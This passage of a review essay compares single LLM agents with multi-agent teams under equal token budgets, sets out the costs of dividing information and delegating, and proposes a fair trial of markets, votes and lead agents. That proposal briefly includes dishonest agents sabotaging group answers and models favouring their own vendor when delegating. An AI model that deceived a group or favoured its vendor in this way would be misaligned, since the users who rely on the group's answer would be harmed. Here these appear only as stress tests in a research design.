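The arrangements differ much more clearly in token use than in score. The pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the ensemble and scored 0.006 better, a difference that could easily be chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov deliberately let computation vary because they regard it as a property of each arrangement. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the pipeline's structure or its extra tokens produced its lead, if the lead is real. The researchers did not test an ensemble of about eleven agents, which would have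 used as many tokens as the pipeline. More tokens did not guarantee a better score, however, since the orchestrator used over three times as many as the ensemble and did no better.

### Equal computation

Arguments for teams of agents often rely on comparisons that use unequal amounts of computation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) criticizes one theoretical analysis for letting every agent in the team run at every step without counting the extra calls.

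*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams under the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. When the limit was 1,000, the members of a team had to share the 1,000 tokens that a single agent could use alone. The questions required several linked facts. The agents ran on Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and no team mixed models. The table gives the average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

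| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Agents working in sequence | Agents with different roles | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela disregard the results at 100 tokens, because no arrangement could reason usefully within that limit. The token limits didn't count final answers, so the teams may have done some of their reasoning in the answers they passed to each other. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was ahead. At 10,000 it was about level with three of the teams, which suggests that those teams offered no advantage but did no harm. Debate sometimes did better than a single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% on the harder set of questions, compared with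 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for a single agent told to analyse the question first.

Agents did not have to use all the tokens they were allowed. On the harder questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, single agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash typically produced fewer than 300 visible reasoning tokens, while the teams working in sequence produced about 500. The single agents therefore seem to have matched or beaten those teams with less computation, though Tran and Kiela caution that Gemini's token counts are approximate.

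A team did have an advantage when the text it worked from was badly damaged. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text with random words, the single agent did better, but at 70% the agents working in sequence did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not reverse the ranking in the same way, so the team's advantage seems to depend on the kind of damage.

Yubin Kim and colleagues, who ran the Google and MIT experiments on teams of agents, reached a compatible conclusion in 2025. According to Tran and Kiela, Kim's group found that with equal computation, teams helped mainly when models were weaker or tasks were harder, and that the benefit shrank or reversed as models improved. The 2026 journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

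Handing work to another agent can also lose information. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy when a lead model delegated parts of a search task. When the answer depended on events after the lead's training, delegation could lower accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better if it used the tools itself. The leads' requests sometimes distorted the question, and useful findings got lost on the way back to the lead.

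These experiments leave out the main reason for using several independently built agents, which is that each may start with facts the others lack. A single agent can replace such a team only if someone gives it all the facts.

### What it costs to divide the facts

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much worse agents perform when information is split between them and they have to combine it by talking. They extended the divided-maze test of *The Collaboration Gap* to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models from seven developers. They compared a single agent that received the whole puzzle with two copies of the same model that received half each and could exchange messages up to 50 times. The "tax" is the single agent's average score minus the pair's.

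This comparison holds the total information constant but not the computation. The single agent gave one answer and had one chance to revise it, while the pairs could talk at length. Since the extra computation should have favoured the pairs, it cannot explain why they did worse.

The weakest models lost about half of their score when they worked in pairs. The strongest models' scores also fell, but by less. All 11 models lost the most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path, where two agents may count squares from different corners. They lost less on questions about relations between things, and the least on puzzles with constraints to satisfy.

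Failed conversations tended to have at least one of four faults. An agent stated something that neither half of the puzzle contained, neither agent asked the other for a missing fact, neither put the two halves together, or one accepted the other's answer without working it out again. Instructions against all four faults raised the pairs' average score by 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, closing 38% of the gap, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Instructions against only the first three closed about 10%. A mechanism that only lets agents communicate may therefore achieve much less than one that also makes them check each other's conclusions.

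Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, with three stronger ones. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored only 0.352 together.

| Stronger model | Two copies of it | Mixed pair, stronger model as first agent | Mixed pair, stronger model as second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

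Every mixed pair did worse than two copies of its stronger member but better than the halfway point between its members' scores, which ranged from 0.577 to 0.642 across the pairs. One capable agent can apparently make up for some of a weak partner's mistakes. Pairing GPT-4.1 nano with Claude or DeepSeek, which come from other developers, worked about as well as pairing it with GPT-5. But GPT-5 was the only partner from the same developer, and all three pairs combined a strong model with a weak one. The test therefore does not show how two equally capable models from different developers would perform together.

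### A fair trial

None of these experiments tests the same agents from different developers under an information market, a vote and a third mechanism. *CoopEval* comes closer than most because it tested models from several developers under four mechanisms. But those mechanisms give agents a reason to cooperate, and the study did not compare ways of combining information held by different agents.

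A fair comparison could start with a question that has a checkable answer. Suppose five agents each know one fact about a software release, and the five facts together determine whether it will pass its tests. The agents could trade in a market, discuss the question and vote, or report to a lead. They should receive the same facts under each mechanism and keep no memory of earlier runs. A limit on computation should cover everything they read and write, including private reasoning. A market price conveys information in far fewer tokens than a discussion, so the experimenter should test each mechanism at several limits.

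Stakes are harder to equalise because a market pays accurate traders, while a vote usually pays nobody. The experimenter could pay the agents that vote correctly a total equal to the market maker's average loss. Otherwise, the market might do better only because agents try harder when they can earn something.

Two baselines would make the scores easier to interpret. A coordinator with all five facts and the same total computation would show how much accuracy is lost when the facts are divided. An agent with only one fact would show how accurate a decision can be without any mechanism. If the coordinator is right 90% of the time, the lone agent 60% and the voters 75%, voting recovers half of the difference. The coordinator can also decide badly, as Sonnet 5 did with the token budget, so the trial should also report the best answer where it can be calculated.

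The trial should include teams from each developer as well as mixed teams. Comparing a mixed team with the average of its members' single-developer teams would separate the effect of mixing from the effect of using stronger models. Agents should also swap positions between runs, because position can affect the result. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.05 higher when GPT-5 went second.

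Some runs should include a dishonest agent whose user gains if the group gets the answer wrong. In others, one user should be able to register extra agents, which would affect a vote more directly than a market. The attackers need time to find a good strategy against each mechanism, because a crude attack can make a weak mechanism look safe. They should also have the same budget against each one.

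The trial should record accuracy as well as tokens, time, any subsidy, how the worst-off user fares, and whether one developer's agents regularly lose to another's. *DecisionBench* (2026) is a partial precedent. It uses 11 models from seven vendors and measures quality, cost, delay and whether models favour their own vendor when they delegate. But it tests only delegation and does not compare mechanisms.

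An auction decides between users who want different things, so a question of fact cannot test it. The experiment needs a second task, such as dividing a token budget, to compare an auction with a vote on the schedule and a decision by a lead agent. The experimenter would have to give users equal money or report poorer users' results separately. Payments to outsiders must count as a cost, because otherwise an auction could look efficient while leaving its users worse off.

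Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm that consensus was worse than the other arrangements, if the true differences are as large as those they observed. Most of the smaller differences would need about 1,100 to 2,500 questions, and distinguishing the ensemble from the orchestrator would need more than a million. Testing three mechanisms with four teams (three single-developer and one mixed), with and without a dishonest agent, would require 24 combinations. At 500 questions each, the resulting 12,000 runs would cost about $1,200 to $4,300 at the prices in their study. Choosing a few important comparisons in advance would reduce the correction for multiple tests that left their results inconclusive.
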